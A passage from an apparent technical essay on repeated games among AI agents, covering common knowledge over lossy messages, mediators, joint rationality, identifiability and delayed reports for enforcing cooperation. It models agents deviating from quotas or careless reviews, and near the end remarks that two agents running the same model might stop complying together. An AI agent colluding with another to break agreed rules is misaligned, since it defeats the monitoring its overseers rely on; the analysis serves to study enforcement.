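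Deviations are rare, and only agent 1 can see them. When it sees one, its software sends agent 2 a message. Each agent's software automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, and each message has a 1% chance of being lost. On average, the agents send a hundred messages before one is lost. By then both know about the deviation, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels.

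Yet in the only equilibrium neither agent ever revokes access. Agent 2 does nothing if it has received no message, because there was probably no deviation. If agent 1 has seen a deviation but received no confirmation, either its message or agent 2's confirmation went missing. A missing message is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message arrived. So agent 1 expects to lose by revoking access, even if agent 2 revokes whenever it has received the message. If agent 2 has received one message but no reply to its confirmation, it faces the same odds about whether agent 1 will revoke access. The same argument applies for every number of messages.

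*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The conclusion depends on payoffs. If an agent lost much less by revoking alone than the agents gain by revoking together, even odds would be enough to justify revoking.

The agents would do better to turn off the confirmations. Suppose agent 1 sends a single message and agent 2 never replies. Agent 1 expects no reply, so silence doesn't change its 99% confidence that agent 2 has the message. Agent 2, once it has the message, is certain that agent 1 saw the deviation. The deviation is therefore common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives. If both plan to revoke, agent 1 expects to gain 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, so the plan is an equilibrium. With automatic confirmations, agent 1 would take silence to mean that its message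 probably failed.

Computer scientists found a similar problem in networks of machines that communicate by messages. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses showed that practical systems cannot attain strict common knowledge, and proposed weaker versions that such systems often can attain.

Uncertain delays are enough to cause the problem, even if every message arrives. Suppose a report has no timestamp and arrives either immediately or after one second. The sender must wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know how long the report took, so it must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows requires another second, so no finite wait is long enough for all of them.

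If the agents share a clock and the report includes its sending time, the report becomes common knowledge one second after that time. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead defines a form of common knowledge for changing situations in which the traditional kind does not arise.

### Signals that are almost public

The copies of a shared meter reading are an example of *almost-public monitoring*. Each agent's signal is private but corresponds to a public one, and an agent that sees an alarm is nearly certain that all the others see one too. In other words, the matching signals are (1 − ε)-evident for a small ε.

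In *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (2002), Mailath and Morris found that strategies remain an equilibrium under this small amount of privacy if they depend only on a fixed number of recent signals and form a strict equilibrium under public monitoring. In a strict equilibrium, any player who departs from the prescribed play does worse.

In the pool, for example, agents could comply if the last reading showed that all four complied or none did, and exceed their quotas otherwise. With an accurate public reading, this is the same one-round collective punishment as before. If agent 1's copy wrongly shows three agents complying, agent 1 exceeds its quota while the others comply. If the copies are correct from then on, all four agents see a reading of three, exceed their quotas in the following round, and then return to compliance. The misreading causes two bad rounds but doesn't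 leave the agents' actions permanently mismatched.

Grim trigger can fail because it has a longer memory. Suppose two agents use it and get copies of a good-or-bad reading. The reading is good with probability 0.5 if exactly one of them complies and 0.2 if neither does. Agent 1 sees a bad reading, puts the odds that agent 2 missed it at 1 to 1,000, and stops complying. It then sees ten good readings. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so after ten they are more than 9 to 1. Agent 1 now believes that agent 2 is still cooperating, and no longer wants to punish.

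Such a run of readings is unlikely, but agents must be willing to follow an equilibrium strategy after any sequence of signals that could occur. Mailath and Morris (2006) generalise the example in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*. If private signals are varied enough, strict equilibria with finitely many states break down whenever early signals can affect play indefinitely. The result applies only to these strategies, so it doesn't rule out achieving the same payoffs in another way, for instance by randomising.

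Short memory restricts the available punishments less than it might seem. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) proves a folk theorem for strategies with limited memory, replacing a flawed proof in Mailath and Morris's 2002 paper. The result also holds for private signals that are almost perfect and almost public.

### Deadlines for a joint response

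Mailath and Olszewski also show that players can use a schedule instead of a long memory. In one of their constructions, every T-th round is an *announcement round*. If the players have kept to the agreement, they play a particular combination of actions in that round, then cooperate for the next T rounds. After a deviation, they switch to a stage-game Nash equilibrium and keep playing it through the announcement round. When they see the wrong actions in that round, they continue the punishment, and don't need to remember the deviation that started it. A deviator can't end the punishment alone, because the others will still play the Nash equilibrium in the announcement round.

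A schedule can also coordinate agents that pass on reports. Suppose agent 2 sees agent 3 deviate in round 10 and tells agent 1 in round 11. Agent 1 then tells agent 4 in round 12. If the messages are reliable and truthful and everyone knows this schedule, the deviation is common knowledge among agents 1, 2 and 4 by round 13. Agent 2 doesn't need confirmation, because the schedule determines when the others will know. Benso's communication phase for networks uses a schedule similarly.

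If each message instead has a 1% chance of going missing, agent 2 is 98% sure that both others will know by round 13. When both messages arrive, the deviation is common 0.98-belief. This can be enough for a joint punishment if the loss from punishing without the others is not too large. Starting the punishment in a fixed round also avoids the uncertain delays that would arise if each agent began as soon as it received the report.

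### That, who and when

Agents may have common knowledge that someone deviated, who it was, or when the punishment starts, and they can have one without the others. If agents 1 and 2 both know that someone deviated, but one suspects agent 3 and the other suspects agent 4, they may each try to revoke a different agent's access. If they agree on agent 3 but act in different rounds, neither attempt succeeds. Common knowledge of the starting round is enough for a return to the stage-game equilibrium in the pool. If an operator announced that everyone would exceed their quotas from round 20, each agent would want to do the same, whether or not it knew why.

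The constructions differ in which of the three they use:

| Construction | That someone deviated | Who deviated | When punishment starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger with an exact public meter | Common knowledge | Not needed | Common knowledge |
| Fudenberg and Maskin's three phases | Common knowledge | Common knowledge | Common knowledge |
| Sekiguchi's random choice in the first round | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
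| Short memory with almost-public signals | Common p-belief about recent signals | Only for targeted punishment | Common p-belief |
| Mailath and Olszewski's announcement rounds, with perfect monitoring | Common knowledge | Not needed | Common knowledge |
| Reliable reports with a deadline | Common knowledge by the deadline | Common knowledge by the deadline | Common knowledge |

In the row for Sekiguchi, each player acts on its own estimate of what its partner will do, and the two may start punishing in different rounds. Enforcement does not in general depend on approximate common knowledge either. Sugaya (2012) notes in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that players with general private signals may lack even approximate common knowledge, although the folk theorem still holds outside exceptional cases.

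## What can be enforced when several agents remain suspects

Agents that share an exact meter may know that someone exceeded a quota without knowing whom to punish. The *suspect set* contains every agent that could have produced the observed evidence by itself. If four agents share the meter, an operator who reads only the meter suspects all four, while each innocent agent can rule itself out.

A large suspect set does not weaken deterrence in the computing pool, where one punishment works against everyone, but it makes deterrence impossible in the scanning example. Renault and Tomala (2004), in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, worked out what a group can enforce in general, including in the many games between these two extremes.

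### Reports to a mediator

Renault and Tomala add a *mediator* to the repeated game. The mediator has no stake in the outcome and exchanges private messages with the players. In each round, it recommends an action to each player, the players act and receive their signals, and each player then reports its signal. A player is *faithful* if it follows the recommendation and reports its signal truthfully. Studying only this protocol doesn't exclude any outcomes, because a mediator could reproduce the outcome of any more elaborate exchange by carrying out the players' part itself.

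For AI agents, a logging service could act as the mediator. The mediator sees no actions and can't punish anyone directly, so it depends on reports that may be false. But it can pool evidence. If agent 2 knows that agent 3 deviated, it can tell the mediator, which can warn the others. The mediator can also stay silent, so the agents can still reach any equilibrium they could reach alone. Any limit on what a group can enforce with a mediator therefore also applies without one.

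Players in this model care only about their long-run average payoff and do not discount future payoffs. A gain in a single round therefore does not raise that average, and the group can spend any finite number of rounds on messages without lowering it.

Some deviations leave no suspects because nobody notices them. A deviation is *undetectable* if the other players' signals stay the same and the deviator can still work out what it should report. An example in *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011) shows why the reporting requirement matters. Two agents get 3 each if both work carefully and 1 each if neither does. A careless agent with a careful partner gets 4, and the partner gets 0. Agent 1 sees nothing, and agent 2 learns what agent 1 did only if agent 2 works carefully.

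Agent 1 would never notice if agent 2 were careless. But the mediator can occasionally tell agent 1 to be careless and then check whether agent 2 reports this correctly. A careless agent 2 would have to guess, and after a wrong answer both agents are careless forever. The mediator makes this check with probability 1/√t in round t. The checks become rare enough that both agents' average payoffs still approach 3, but stay frequent enough to catch an agent that is careless in a substantial share of rounds. Without the mediator, each agent can get only 1.

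### Two suspects and one hour

The main example in the 2004 paper has three players and can be illustrated with a server. Agent 3 runs the server, and agents 1 and 2 can draw on a reserve of two hours of server time per round. If only one of them draws on the reserve, it gets both hours, and if both do, each gets one. Agent 3 can close the reserve, but then it has to give one hour to either agent 1 or agent 2. The table lists the payoffs of agents 1 and 2, in that order.

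| Agent 3's choice | Neither draws | Only agent 1 draws | Only agent 2 draws | Both draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reserve open | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Close it and give agent 2 an hour | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Close it and give agent 1 an hour | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 observe nothing. While the reserve is open, agent 3 learns whether exactly one of them drew on it, but not which one. Agent 3's payoff is always 0, so it can't gain by lying to the mediator.

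Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree never to touch the reserve, which gives them 0 each. Agent 3 can hold agent 1 to 0 by always giving the hour to agent 2, and it can hold agent 2 to 0 by always giving it to agent 1. Each agent's minmax payoff is therefore 0, and individual rationality permits the agreement. Yet the group can't enforce it:

1. Suppose agent 1 ignores its recommendations and tosses a fair coin in every round to decide whether to draw. Whatever agent 2 does, the chance that exactly one of them draws is 1/2.
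2. If agent 2 tosses the coins instead, agent 3's signals have the same probabilities. The mediator therefore gets the same reports on average, and sends agent 3 the same recommendations on average.
3. Let w be the expected share of rounds in which the reserve is open, m the share in which agent 3 gives agent 2 an hour, and e the share in which it gives agent 1 an hour. These shares don't depend on which agent is tossing coins, and w + m + e = 1.
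4. While the reserve is open, an agent that tosses coins averages 1 if the other agent leaves the reserve alone and 1/2 if the other draws. Agent 1 can therefore get at least w/2 + e by tossing coins, and agent 2 can get at least w/2 + m.
5. These two amounts add up to at least 1. If the agreed payoffs x₁ and x₂ add up to less than 1, at least one agent gains by tossing coins.

So the group can enforce an agreement only if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Any feasible agreement that meets this condition is also enforceable. At the first sign of a deviation, agent 3 closes the reserve for good and, in every later round, gives the hour to agent 1 with probability r and to agent 2 with probability 1 − r. When x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the group can choose r so that r ≤ x₁ and 1 − r ≤ x₂, and neither agent gains by deviating. For example, agents 1 and 2 might agree to leave the reserve alone in odd rounds and both draw on it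 in even rounds. Each then averages 1/2, and setting r = 1/2 deters both.

Alternating long punishments does not overcome this limit. Agent 3 could favour agent 2, then agent 1, and so on, making each turn far longer than all the earlier ones combined. Each agent's running average payoff would then repeatedly fall close to 0, but whenever one agent's did, the other's would be close to 1. As Renault and Tomala point out, this deters only players that judge a strategy by the lowest level to which their average keeps returning.

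### Joint rationality

The coin tosses by agents 1 and 2 are *similar decisions*. A decision is an agent's plan, possibly random, for what to do after each recommendation and what to report after each signal in one round. Decisions by different agents are similar if the mediator would receive reports with the same probabilities under either one, whatever combination of actions it recommends. If two decisions aren't similar, these probabilities differ for at least one combination, so the mediator can tell the decisions apart by recommending every combination now and then.

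To state the general condition, give each agent i a weight qᵢ of at least 0, with weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the agreed payoffs is x·q = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … . Now define

l(q) = min over p of max over δ of Σᵢ qᵢ uᵢ(δᵢ, p).

Here p is the probability distribution from which the mediator draws its recommendations. The list δ contains one decision for each agent with a positive weight, and these decisions must all be similar to one another. The term uᵢ(δᵢ, p) is agent i's expected payoff if it follows δᵢ while everyone else is faithful. So l(q) is the lowest weighted average of their payoffs that the mediator can hold the suspects to when they choose the best deviations that it can't tell apart.

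A payoff vector x is *jointly rational* if x·q ≥ l(q) for all weights q. If this fails for some q, the suspects have similar deviations whose weighted payoff exceeds x·q whatever the mediator recommends, so at least one of them gains by deviating.

In the server example, l(q) is the smaller of q₁ and q₂ when agents 1 and 2 have all the weight. With equal weights, the condition is x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≥ 1/2, or x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. With all the weight on agent 1, it is x₁ ≥ 0, which is agent 1's individual rationality condition. Joint rationality always includes individual rationality in this way, although a mediator can sometimes lower the minmax payoff by coordinating the punishers' random choices.

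Renault and Tomala's theorem is

C = g(P) ∩ JR.

C is the set of payoff vectors that the players can sustain in equilibrium with a mediator. P is the set of probability distributions over joint actions under which no player has a deviation that is both undetectable and profitable, and g(P) is the set of their expected payoffs. JR is the set of jointly rational payoffs, and ∩ means that a payoff vector must belong to both sets. The theorem covers any number of players and any signals, including random ones.

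Joint rationality is no stricter than individual rationality in two cases. With two players, the players can punish both suspects fully by minmaxing each other. With three or more players and perfect monitoring, most reports are true even if the deviator lies, so the mediator can identify the deviator. Deviations by different players are then never similar, and the theorem becomes the folk theorem. If nobody observes anything, however, all decisions are similar, and the players can get only what a mediator could achieve in the stage game played once.

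The theorem also explains the scanning example. If any of the three agents always skips its scan, the owner makes the same announcement every round, so these deviations are similar. The agents receive three hours in total whatever the mediator recommends. With a weight of 1/3 on each agent, l(q) is therefore at least 1, and joint rationality requires x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3. Each scan lowers the total by 0.3, so only an agreement with no scans meets the condition.

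Ties of this kind can't arise if, for instance, at least two other agents see each agent's actions. They can arise on a network where two agents have exactly the same neighbours, and punishing one suspect may then reward the other, as Laclau (2012) found in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*.

### One agent's word against another's

An innocent agent can remain a suspect even if it saw exactly what the deviator did. Renault and Tomala's 2011 survey changes the server example so that agents 1 and 2 see each other's actions perfectly and agent 3 sees nothing. An agent that draws alone now gets 3, and the hour agent 3 can give away is worth 2. If both draw, each still gets 1.

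Suppose agent 1 draws in every round and always reports that agent 2 drew, while agent 2 truthfully reports that agent 1 drew. The mediator would receive the same two accusations if agent 2 were drawing and lying while agent 1 told the truth. Agent 2 knows who deviated, but it relies on agent 3 to hold agent 1 to 0, and agent 3's only evidence against agent 1 is agent 2's report.

By the earlier argument, an agent that draws and lies gets at least 1 when the reserve is open and 2 when agent 3 gives it the hour. The amounts that agents 1 and 2 can secure add up to at least 2, so the group can enforce only agreements with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. If everyone saw all actions, it could enforce any feasible payoffs, with totals from 0 to 3. If nobody saw anything, the total would have to be exactly 2. Two private witnesses therefore make some totals above 2 enforceable but none below 2, so they don't help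 to enforce restraint.

### Adjusting the punishment to the evidence

In the server example, agent 3 could choose one lottery and use it forever. The mediator can sometimes do better by adjusting the punishment in response to what the suspects do during it.

In another of Renault and Tomala's examples, agents 1 and 2 each decide whether to comply, and agent 3 learns only whether both did. Agent 3 then chooses between two responses. The table gives the payoff of the one agent that may be deviating, when the other complies.

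| Agent 3's response | Agent 1, if it complies | Agent 1, if it does not | Agent 2, if it complies | Agent 2, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard on agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard on agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If neither agent 1 nor agent 2 complies, both get 1 under either response. The agents agree that 1 and 2 will both comply in three quarters of the rounds, while agent 3 uses the response that is hard on agent 1, and that neither will comply in the remaining quarter. This gives agents 1 and 2 an average of 1/4 each.

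Suppose agent 3 sees a violation in a round when agents 1 and 2 should both have complied. The mediator tells both agents to comply from then on. It tells agent 3 to use the response that punishes agent 1 with probability p, and the one that punishes agent 2 otherwise. If p stays fixed, agent 1 can get 1 − p by always complying and agent 2 can get p by never complying. At least one of these payoffs is 1/2 or more, so a fixed p cannot deter both agents from breaking an agreement worth 1/4.

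However, agent 1 gains only in rounds when it complies, and agent 2 gains only in rounds when it doesn't. Let λ be the fraction of rounds in which agent 3 sees full compliance during the punishment. If agent 1 is the deviator, it averages (1 − p)λ. If agent 2 is the deviator, it averages p(1 − λ). When the mediator sets p equal to λ, both expressions become λ(1 − λ), which is never more than 1/4. The mediator can therefore deter both agents without finding out which one deviated.

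Setting p to the frequency observed so far isn't enough if a deviator changes its behaviour over time. Agent 1 could refuse to comply for the first 37% of a long punishment, which would bring p down to 0, and then comply for the rest. Because p would rise too slowly, agent 1 would average about 0.37.

The mathematician David Blackwell's theory of *approachability*, published in 1956, provides a rule that prevents this. It applies to a player who wants to control several average payoffs at once, and it gives the conditions under which the player can bring them all into a target set whatever the opponent does. Here the mediator keeps two running averages, one of what agent 1 would have earned if it were the deviator and one of what agent 2 would have earned. It can calculate both from agent 3's reports and responses. In each round:

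- If only one average is above 1/4, agent 3 uses the response that is hard on that agent.
- If agent 1's average is above 1/4 by e₁ and agent 2's by e₂, the mediator sets p = e₁/(e₁ + e₂).
- If neither is above 1/4, agent 3 can use either response.

To see why this works, suppose both averages are too high, and weight the agents by q₁ = e₁/(e₁ + e₂) and q₂ = e₂/(e₁ + e₂). In a round with full compliance, agent 1's expected payoff is 1 − p = q₂, which contributes q₁q₂ to the weighted payoff. In a round without full compliance, agent 2's expected payoff is p = q₁, which also contributes q₁q₂. The deviator's choice therefore does not change the weighted payoff, and q₁q₂ is at most 1/4. Over a long punishment, the averages fall to 1/4 or just above it.

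The value of l(q) in this example is q₁q₂, so joint rationality requires

q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ ≥ q₁q₂ for all weights q₁ and q₂.

Dividing by q₁q₂ gives x₁/q₂ + x₂/q₁ ≥ 1. The smallest value that the left side can take is (√x₁ + √x₂)², so the condition is

√x₁ + √x₂ ≥ 1.

Payoffs of 0.25 each just meet the condition, as do payoffs of 0.16 for agent 1 and 0.36 for agent 2. Because the boundary is curved, no finite list of linear inequalities describes what the group can enforce. Such a list always exists when there are two players and their actions exactly determine the signals.

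The proof of the general theorem turns the mediator's task into a two-player game against a *cheater*. Chance decides which agent the cheater is, and only the cheater learns the result. The mediator needs a single strategy that holds the cheater's payoff to x₁ if it is agent 1, to x₂ if it is agent 2, and so on. A theorem Elon Kohlberg proved in 1975 using Blackwell's method implies that such a strategy exists if and only if x·q ≥ l(q) for all q. If the reports rule out an agent, for instance because it passed a randomised test, the mediator no longer has to keep that agent's payoff down.

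### Discounting, and enforcement without a mediator

Joint rationality remains necessary when players discount future payoffs. Renault and Tomala's survey proves that every Nash equilibrium payoff lies in g(P) ∩ JR, at any discount factor and with or without a mediator. So in the original server example, the group could not enforce an agreement that nobody touches the reserve, even with more patience or better communication.

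The strategies that achieve the payoffs in C are less practical. With random signals, the mediator in the 2004 paper compares the reports with their expected frequencies over blocks of rounds. Block m lasts m¹⁰ rounds, so the third block takes 59,049. If the reports in block m fail this test, the punishment continues to the end of block m². Players who don't discount lose nothing from such long tests, but a discounting player could profit from deviating during them.

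A later result covers patient players who do discount future payoffs and have no mediator, but under more restrictive monitoring. Laclau and Tomala (2017), in *Repeated games with public deterministic monitoring*, assume that players do not randomise and that they all see the same signal, which their actions determine exactly, as with an accurate meter. They characterise the payoffs that can be sustained, as players become more patient, in perfect equilibria, which exclude empty threats. These payoffs must be jointly rational and *admissible*. A payoff is admissible if players can achieve it with actions from which nobody has an undetectable and profitable deviation. The equilibrium strategies combine cooperation, punishments and rewards, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, but use Blackwell's method for the punishments.

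The ban on randomising can change what the group can enforce. In the example with two responses, suppose the suspects can predict which response agent 3 will use. Agent 1 would comply whenever the response is hard on agent 2, and agent 2 would refuse to comply whenever it is hard on agent 1. Each could also copy the other's pattern in the remaining rounds without lowering its own payoff, so agent 3 would see the same signals from both. One of the suspects would earn 1 in every round, and the condition would become x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 instead of √x₁ + √x₂ ≥ 1. The lowest equal payoffs that the group could enforce would rise from 1/4 to 1/2.

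Direct communication can sometimes replace the mediator. Heller, Solan and Tomala, in *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, prove that if at least three players always have the same information, talking among themselves lets them reach every payoff they could reach with a mediator. The result applies to a shared meter but not to the four partial logs, which give each agent different information.

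Joint rationality also matters when players see all actions but have private information about the game itself. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have both inspected a machine, and one acts as if it were fast while the other acts as if it were slow. Agent 3, which hasn't inspected it, knows that one of them is lying but not which. *Belief-free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Lovo and Tomala, 2009) studies equilibria in which each player's strategy is optimal whatever it believes about the others' information. The players discount future payoffs and have no mediator. If their reports contradict one another, a "penitence" phase gives every suspect less than its agreed payoff. If a player visibly takes the wrong action, the others punish that player alone.

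All these results protect an agreement only against a single deviator. In the example with two responses, agents 1 and 2 could both stop complying for good. Each would then get 1 per round, instead of 1/4 under the agreement, and neither of agent 3's responses would reduce that payoff. Two agents that run the same model might well do this at the same time.

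## When noisy signals can tell one deviator from another

The group has to punish suspects together only when their deviations produce signals with the same probabilities. With noisy evidence, these probabilities often differ a little, so some signals are more likely if agent 1 deviated and others if agent 2 did, though no single signal proves who it was. This property, called *identifiability*, is the central condition in the folk theorem that *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves for noisy public signals.

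### Ranks for detection and attribution

In the earlier example, two agents review each other's code. Each gets 1 per round if both are careful. If only one is careful, the careless agent gets 1.5 and the careful one gets −0.5. Their code now runs in one service, where agent 1 reviews module 1 and agent 2 reviews module 2. After each round, both see the same signal, either "ok" or "fault".

| Behaviour | ok | fault |
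|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only agent 1 careless | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only agent 2 careless | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For each agent i, the matrix Pᵢ has one row for each of the agent's actions and one column for each signal. Each row gives the probabilities of the signals under that action, holding the other agent's behaviour fixed. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. Agent i has *individual full rank* if the rank of Pᵢ equals the number of its actions. No action then produces the same signal probabilities as another action or a random mixture of others. Here P₁ has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), so its rank is 2, and the same is true of P₂. The agents can therefore detect carelessness by either one.

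We test attribution by stacking the two matrices. The row for careful behaviour appears in both, so with two actions each the rank can be at most 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Agents i and j have *pairwise full rank* if the stacked matrix reaches this maximum. In general the maximum is |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1, where |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions. In the example the rank is 2, because the two careless rows are identical.

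Now suppose the service also records which module failed.

| Behaviour | ok | fault in module 1 | fault in module 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only agent 1 careless | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Only agent 2 careless | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Faults are exactly as common as before, but none of the three rows is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 3 and the agents have pairwise full rank.

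A weaker condition, *pairwise identifiability*, requires only that the rank of the stacked matrix equal rank(P₁) + rank(P₂) − 1. The difference matters when an agent has actions that no signal can separate. For example, agent 1 might be able to do its careful review in the morning or in the evening, with the time making no difference to anyone. It would then have three actions, and pairwise full rank would require a rank of 4, which three signals can't provide. But P₁ would still have rank 2, so pairwise identifiability would still hold.

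These conditions compare two agents at a time, so a larger group doesn't necessarily need more signals. Three signals can be enough for any number of agents with two actions each, provided that no two agents' deviations shift the signal probabilities in the same proportions. The exact meter on the computing pool fails these conditions for every pair, because it shows the same reading whichever agent exceeds its quota.

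### What the agents gain from separate signals

If the only signals are "ok" and "fault", the agents can deter carelessness by punishing both of them after a fault. Carelessness saves an agent 0.5 and raises the chance of a fault by 0.3, so the punishment must reduce each agent's future payoffs by at least 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. But faults also occur in 10% of rounds when both agents are careful, so the punishment lowers each agent's average payoff per round by 0.167, from a possible 1 to 0.833.

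Wolitzky shows that the two can do no better than this if they always act alike, however patient they are. At δ = 0.9 they need to start permanent punishment after 22% of faults, and at δ = 0.99 after only 2%. More patient agents therefore need to punish less often, but they also lose more when the punishment starts, and these effects cancel exactly.

Moving payoffs from one agent to the other doesn't help either. If agent 1 had to compensate agent 2 after every fault, agent 1 would be more careful, but agent 2 would profit from faults and be less careful.

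With separate signals, agents can deter carelessness by compensating each other. Suppose an agent pays its partner 2.5 whenever its own module fails. If both are careful, each pays in 5% of rounds and receives a payment in 5%, so the payments cancel on average. If agent 1 is careless, it pays in 30% of rounds and receives a payment in 10%, for an average loss of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. This equals what it saved by being careless, so a slightly larger payment deters carelessness. Both agents then get the full average of 1. If refusing to pay ends cooperation for good, they are willing to pay when δ is at least 0.71.

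In equilibrium no agent deviates, so an agent that has to pay was only unlucky, and its payment does not show that it broke the agreement. The group needs to know only which signals each agent would make more likely by deviating.

Agents that can't pay each other can trade future favours. They might agree that in 2% of rounds one of them may be careless while the other does all the work. Normally they share these rest rounds equally, and each averages 0.99. Giving one of agent 1's rest rounds to agent 2 transfers 2 from agent 1 to agent 2, so a payment of 2.5 corresponds to slightly more than one rest round. The more patient the agents are, the smaller a debt of this size is relative to their future earnings.

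The theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin generalises this. If every efficient combination of actions has pairwise full rank for all pairs, and the group can vary each player's payoff separately, patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that everyone prefers to a stage-game Nash equilibrium. To support payoffs below that equilibrium, down to the minmax level, players who are punishing someone must also be able to tell from the signals whether any of them has stopped. Pairwise identifiability can replace pairwise full rank as long as some system of rewards and penalties would deter each player separately. Their proof of that step contained an error, which they corrected in a later *Erratum* without changing the result.

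A rank condition can hold even when the evidence is weak. If carelessness by agent 1 gave (0.60, 0.21, 0.19) and carelessness by agent 2 gave (0.60, 0.19, 0.21), the rank would still be 3. But a careless agent would pay only slightly more often than it received, so the payment would have to be 25 instead of 2.5. The agents would be willing to make it only if δ were at least 0.96.

### Partners who see only success or failure

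*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) gives the best-known example of the loss when identifiability fails. Two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂ without seeing each other's effort, and their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, capped at 1. Success adds 1 to each partner's payoff, and effort a reduces a partner's own payoff by qa².

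When q = 2.8, each partner gets 0.268 in the one-round equilibrium. If both chose the efficient effort of 0.357, each would get 0.357. But no equilibrium of the repeated game gives the partners an average payoff above 0.30, at any δ below 1.

The partners can reach 0.30 by each putting in an effort of 0.5 until the project fails, then returning to the one-round equilibrium forever. This effort is more than is efficient, so they give up some payoff in every round, but it makes success certain. A failure therefore proves that someone has deviated, and the partners never punish by accident.

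Radner and colleagues explain the loss by comparing two partners with an employer and a worker. When evidence is noisy, a group must reward an agent after good outcomes as well as punish it after bad ones. If only the worker's effort is hidden, the employer can pay for the reward. If both partners' efforts are hidden, a success has to raise both payoffs above their average, which is impossible if that average is already as high as it can be.

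The loss also depends on discounting. If the partners cared only about their long-run average payoffs, they could reach any efficient payoffs that both preferred to the one-round equilibrium, because long tests would not lower those averages.

### Private signals and public reports

Under private monitoring, the agents have no shared signal to base such payments on. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) let players announce what they have seen. Their leading example is again secret price cutting among firms that see only their own sales.

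Suppose agent 3 tests the service and is the only one to see which module failed. After each round it announces the result, and agents 1 and 2 pay each other as before. The announcement moves money between the other two agents but doesn't change agent 3's payoff, so agent 3 has no reason to lie, and telling the truth is consistent with equilibrium.

Kandori and Matsushima's conditions make it possible to tell which member of any pair of players deviated. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite explain in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) that the private signals of the other n − 2 players must reveal deviations by either member of the pair and distinguish between them. This requires at least three players. In a group of four, agents 3 and 4 would judge agents 1 and 2, agents 2 and 4 would judge agents 1 and 3, and so on.

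Agent 3 neither gains nor loses by lying, so it would accept any bribe to lie, and it would make up the test results if testing the service took any effort or money. McLean and colleagues therefore study equilibria in which every deviation that affects anyone's payoffs, including a false report, lowers the deviator's own payoff by at least some fixed amount. They do this by making each agent's future payoff depend on everyone's reports, including its own. This can work if the agents' signals are related, because a false report then tends to fit badly with the others.

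In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) designs a contract for a monitor whose observations are private and costly. A mediator could also use the kind of secret check that Renault and Tomala describe. It would tell agent 1 to be careless in a few rounds and reward agent 3 for the extra faults it reports in module 1. Agent 3 doesn't know which rounds these are, so it has to test the service to earn the reward.

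### Why delaying reports helps

Agents can also lose less from punishment if they learn the results later. Suppose the signal is again only "ok" or "fault", and agent 3 records it privately for T rounds before publishing all the results. Agents 1 and 2 both receive a penalty only if all T rounds had a fault.

With T = 2, careful agents receive the penalty with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If one of them is careless in one round, the probability rises to 0.04. To deter this, the penalty must be 0.5/0.03 = 16.7. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 16.7 = 0.167, the same as with immediate reports, but agents now face it once every two rounds instead of every round. The results below ignore discounting within a block.

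| Rounds per report | Penalty needed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 167 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 16,667 | 0.967 |

Delay can make up for missing attribution, since the agents get close to 1 without ever learning which module failed. But the penalties are taken from payoffs in later rounds, and the agents must have that much to lose, so the penalties soon require extreme patience.

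The agents must keep their test results secret until the block ends. If agents 1 and 2 learned that the first round had gone well, they would know that no penalty could follow, and would be careless until the next block. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce introduced this use of delay in 1991, and Olivier Compte applied it to private signals in 1998. Compte assumed that players can learn nothing from their own signals about what the others have recorded. If agent 1's tests were related to agent 3's, agent 1 could conclude from a run of good results that it was safe from a penalty.

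*Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara 2005) removes this assumption in some cases. For each round, the group uses everyone's reports to draw a random score of 0 or 1 for each agent. It sets the probabilities so that an agent expects the same chance of a 1 whatever it has observed, as long as it complies, and a higher chance if it deviates or lies. The agent is penalized only if all its scores in the block are 1. Since its own observations never change the odds, deviating never becomes safe partway through the block.

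This method works even for two players, because a player's own report can affect its penalty. It needs signals of the right kind for only one player. The other players' penalties go to that player, so the group as a whole loses nothing from them, and delay keeps the loss from that player's own penalty small.

### Identifying who is innocent

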